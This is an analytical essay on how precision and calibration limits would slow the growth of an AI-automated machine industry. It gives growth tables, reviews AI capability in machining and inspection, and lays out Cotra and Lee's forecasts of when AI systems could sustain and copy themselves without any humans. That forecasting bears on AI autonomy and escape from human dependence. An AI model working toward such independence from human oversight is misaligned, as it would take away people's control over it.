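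Suppose, pessimistically, that extra measuring means the industry needs 5% more equipment for the same output, and that an extra tenth of its finished machines fail inspection and are worthless. In the one-product economy, the yearly output of new machines falls from 64% to 0.64 × 0.9/1.05, or about 55%. Subtracting 5% for replacements leaves a growth rate of 0.50. The industry then doubles in 1.4 years instead of 1.2, and grows a thousandfold in about 14 years instead of 12.

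| Extra equipment for measuring | Extra loss | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| 5% | None | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 10% of finished machines | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 10% of everything made, including materials | 0.43 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 20% of finished machines | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% of finished machines | 0.16 | 4.2 |

Losing a tenth of everything the industry makes does more harm than losing a tenth of the finished machines alone, because the industry uses about half its output to make the rest. The loss reduces what is left over from each dollar of output from 48 cents to 38, a drop of about a fifth. Remelting bad parts would recover some of the metal but not the machine time.

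All these losses are assumed to be constant, which is fair only if the carry-over factor for every important error is below 1. Otherwise scrap would increase with each generation, and growth would slow until it stopped. In the one-product economy with 5% extra equipment, growth stops when the factories lose about 44% of everything they make.

### When accuracy would cost much more

Controlling accuracy would take a larger share of the work in a small factory cut off from suppliers, because a measuring room takes nearly as much work to build for ten machines as for five hundred. Suppose the room and its instruments take as much work to build as five machine tools. They add 1% to the equipment of a factory with 500 tools, but 50% to that of a seed factory with ten, which lowers the seed factory's growth rate from 0.59 to 0.38 even if no more parts are scrapped. This percentage falls as the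 factory grows. A greater danger in the early years is that one broken instrument with no replacement could stop all precise work.

A fault in a reference does more damage the faster the industry grows. If a master gauge goes wrong and nobody notices for a year, nearly half the machines in use will have been built since the fault. In an economy that grows by 3% a year and replaces 5% of its machines, the share would be about 8%. Scrapping all the affected machines would set the fast-growing industry back by a little over a year, but many of them could probably be corrected, and parts that never depended on that gauge would be fine. Checking the master against an independent one every month would limit the affected share to about 5%.

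The first few years of an industrial boom could also be difficult because the calibration laboratories and skilled scrapers that machine-tool builders rely on would be scarce. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output now and 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, and he notes in AI Frontiers that the machine tools needed to build robots are already in short supply. Builders in a hurry might ship machines before aligning them properly, and those machines would then make the next ones.

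### What AI systems can do in a machine shop

In early 2025 language models were poor at planning even simple machining. Karvonen (2025), in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, asked several of them how to make a small brass part that most machinists would find routine. Most couldn't describe the part correctly from its picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could, but its plans would have failed in the shop. The part was more than ten times as long as it was thick, so it would have bent or vibrated under the tool. Its plans didn't account for this, and they also called for drilling a hole in the end covered by the clamp.

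Karvonen, who had worked as a machinist, would have started with a much thicker bar and cut it to its final diameter in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal supported the part. Textbooks usually recommend several light cuts instead. Karvonen argues that machinists learn such tricks from each other and rarely write them down.

Models from early 2026 did better. *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts* describes a test by Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of the firm Amodo. The models had to read an engineering drawing and list every lathe operation needed to make the part, and a program marked each plan on 30 to 50 points. A single mistake usually ruins a part, so a plan generally needed full marks to work. The models sometimes got full marks on the simpler part but never on the harder one. They usually aimed for the middle of the tolerance, and always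 rejected a bar that was slightly too short to grip. But they sometimes forgot a step, such as supporting the free end of the workpiece, and asking them to check their own plans didn't help. Much stronger models have come out since.

A newer approach gives the model tools for the geometry. *MillBill* (2026) describes an agent that takes a digital model of a part, recognizes its features, chooses how to hold it, and writes the program for a milling machine. It then simulates the cut, measures where the result differs from the design, and traces each difference to the operation that caused it. A machinist measures and corrects in the same way, but a simulation of shapes alone won't reveal a worn tool or a warm spindle. According to the paper, this kind of planning still relies on human experts in practice. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision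 Support in Manufacturing* (2026) cites earlier work on the risks of having a model write cutting paths as if they were ordinary text.

Inspection seems to be further along. In *Closed-loop sweep planning for robotic 3D laser inspection*, Cao, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a system that scans only as much of a part as it needs to decide whether the part is within tolerance. It took 16 seconds on average to judge a broken gear, while standard industrial scans took 41 to 47. Most automated measurement still follows a plan somebody prepared in advance, but the system in *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) works out what to measure from a written instruction.

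These systems still need people to handle unfamiliar faults. The agent in *PACE-SIMS* (2026) runs an instrument that analyses the composition of materials. If a reading looks bad although the settings are normal, the agent repeats it once at a spare spot on the sample. If the repeat fails, or the fault doesn't fit any known category, the agent stops and waits for a person.

Somebody also has to load the machine. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had language models move a simulated robot arm around a kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When the models chose every movement, they succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. They did far better when they supervised a separate controller trained for the arm, and newer models did better than older ones. A factory wouldn't need a language model to choose every movement, since its trays, grippers and machines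 could be designed to fit each other.

Karvonen doubts that AI will learn physical work quickly, because mistakes are expensive and feedback is slow, with some defects showing up only years later. That is a good argument about the hardness of steel or the life of a bearing, but learning to make a part the right size is much easier, because a gauge can measure the result within minutes. Andy suspects that machine shops already have excellent training data on old hard drives, where drawings and inspection results are stored with the programs that cut the parts.

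Shops also may not use robots that can do the work. Albert, who works at a small American shop that makes boat anchors and has four machinists, says in CUNY's *Silicon Valley sees America's factories as AI's next proving ground* (2026) that he doesn't see robots walking around his shop floor. He says part of the shop's ethos is not wasting time or money.

### Accuracy beside the other limits

Several other limits could slow growth more than accuracy does in the rough example. The figures in the next table are Binder's, except for those from that example. The figures that start from 0.79 leave out his allowances for mining and delays.

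| Limit | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 5% more equipment and 10% more scrapped machines | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Buildings that take an extra two years to become useful | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| All power from nuclear plants | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| All power from solar panels with four-hour batteries | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Robots and computing ten times as expensive | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.59 | 0.32 |

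Chips may be a tighter limit than the table suggests. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so it could still grow even if chips were expensive. But his tables group all of an industry's equipment together, so they wouldn't show a shortage of one crucial machine. A single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Their mirrors have to be accurate to a fraction of a nanometre, and each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres. An industry could build good lathes for decades without being able to make such a machine. The accuracy these machines need could therefore limit growth directly, by holding back the supply of computing for new robots.

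Cotra thinks chip-making is already a bottleneck. In Cotra and Lee, she says TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects within a year or two. She and the interviewer, Clara Collier, see this as a strong reason to automate chip factories. Lee isn't sure labor is what limits the factories. He guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there to fix problems.

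Humanoid robots may matter less than many forecasters assume. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* argues that factories would do better with chains of simple machines that each make one motion. If such a machine costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the same money buys a thousand times the output. These machines should also be easier to keep accurate, because most of their errors would be systematic. The article predicts that AI will do the hard part, which is designing and building so many specialized machines.

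### Cotra and Lee on machines without people

The forecasts differ far more about when machines could do without people than about how fast they would then multiply. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. AI systems would reach it when they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human died. They would have to run the mines, chip factories and power stations, and repair everything that broke. Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

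Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of it never happening. Accuracy adds two years to a thousandfold expansion, which hardly matters next to a gap of 40 years unless poor accuracy is one of the reasons people are still needed.

Lee's argument rests partly on repair. He imagines a prototype robot that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery, and breaks down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Six years earlier, he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on pavements and expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, and he suspects maintenance is part of the reason. Even after somebody builds a robot as capable as a person, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions that are cheap and easy to fix.

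By Binder's figures, a robot that costs $30,000 and does $260,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about six weeks. Lee is right that a robot that lasted only a week would be useless, but one that lasted a year would earn back its cost more than eight times over. Binder puts the current cost of humanoid robots nearer to $200,000, and at that price a robot would need to last about nine months to pay for itself. Repair therefore looks like a serious obstacle for today's robots, but one that fairly ordinary improvements could remove.

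Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their control, which AI is improving quickly, than by their bodies. Companies already make at least thousands of humanoids a year, and if production of good ones doubled every year, she would extrapolate the trend as people do for solar panels. Binder agrees about the bodies, and points out in AI Frontiers that amputees farm and weld with split hooks that have no sense of touch. Lee replies that robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them, though he accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned the machines around them.

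Collier and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge outside chip factories. Collier asked about the thousands of less profitable steps further up the supply chain, which nobody has much reason to automate one by one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, much as language models learned to code, converse and write essays at about the same time from the same broad training. Precision work includes many such steps. For example, a robot trained to assemble chip-making equipment might still have to learn how to scrape a surface plate.

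Cotra also thinks very capable AI systems might bypass conventional factories by directing laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that such technology would take decades to develop.

The remaining human jobs might be few but hard to fill. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one. But those people would have to be able to learn the task and get to where it is done. Lee points out that the last 1% of the work at a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile, and thinks an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people for such jobs. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain AI today. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production,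 count the people each step requires, and track how the number falls.
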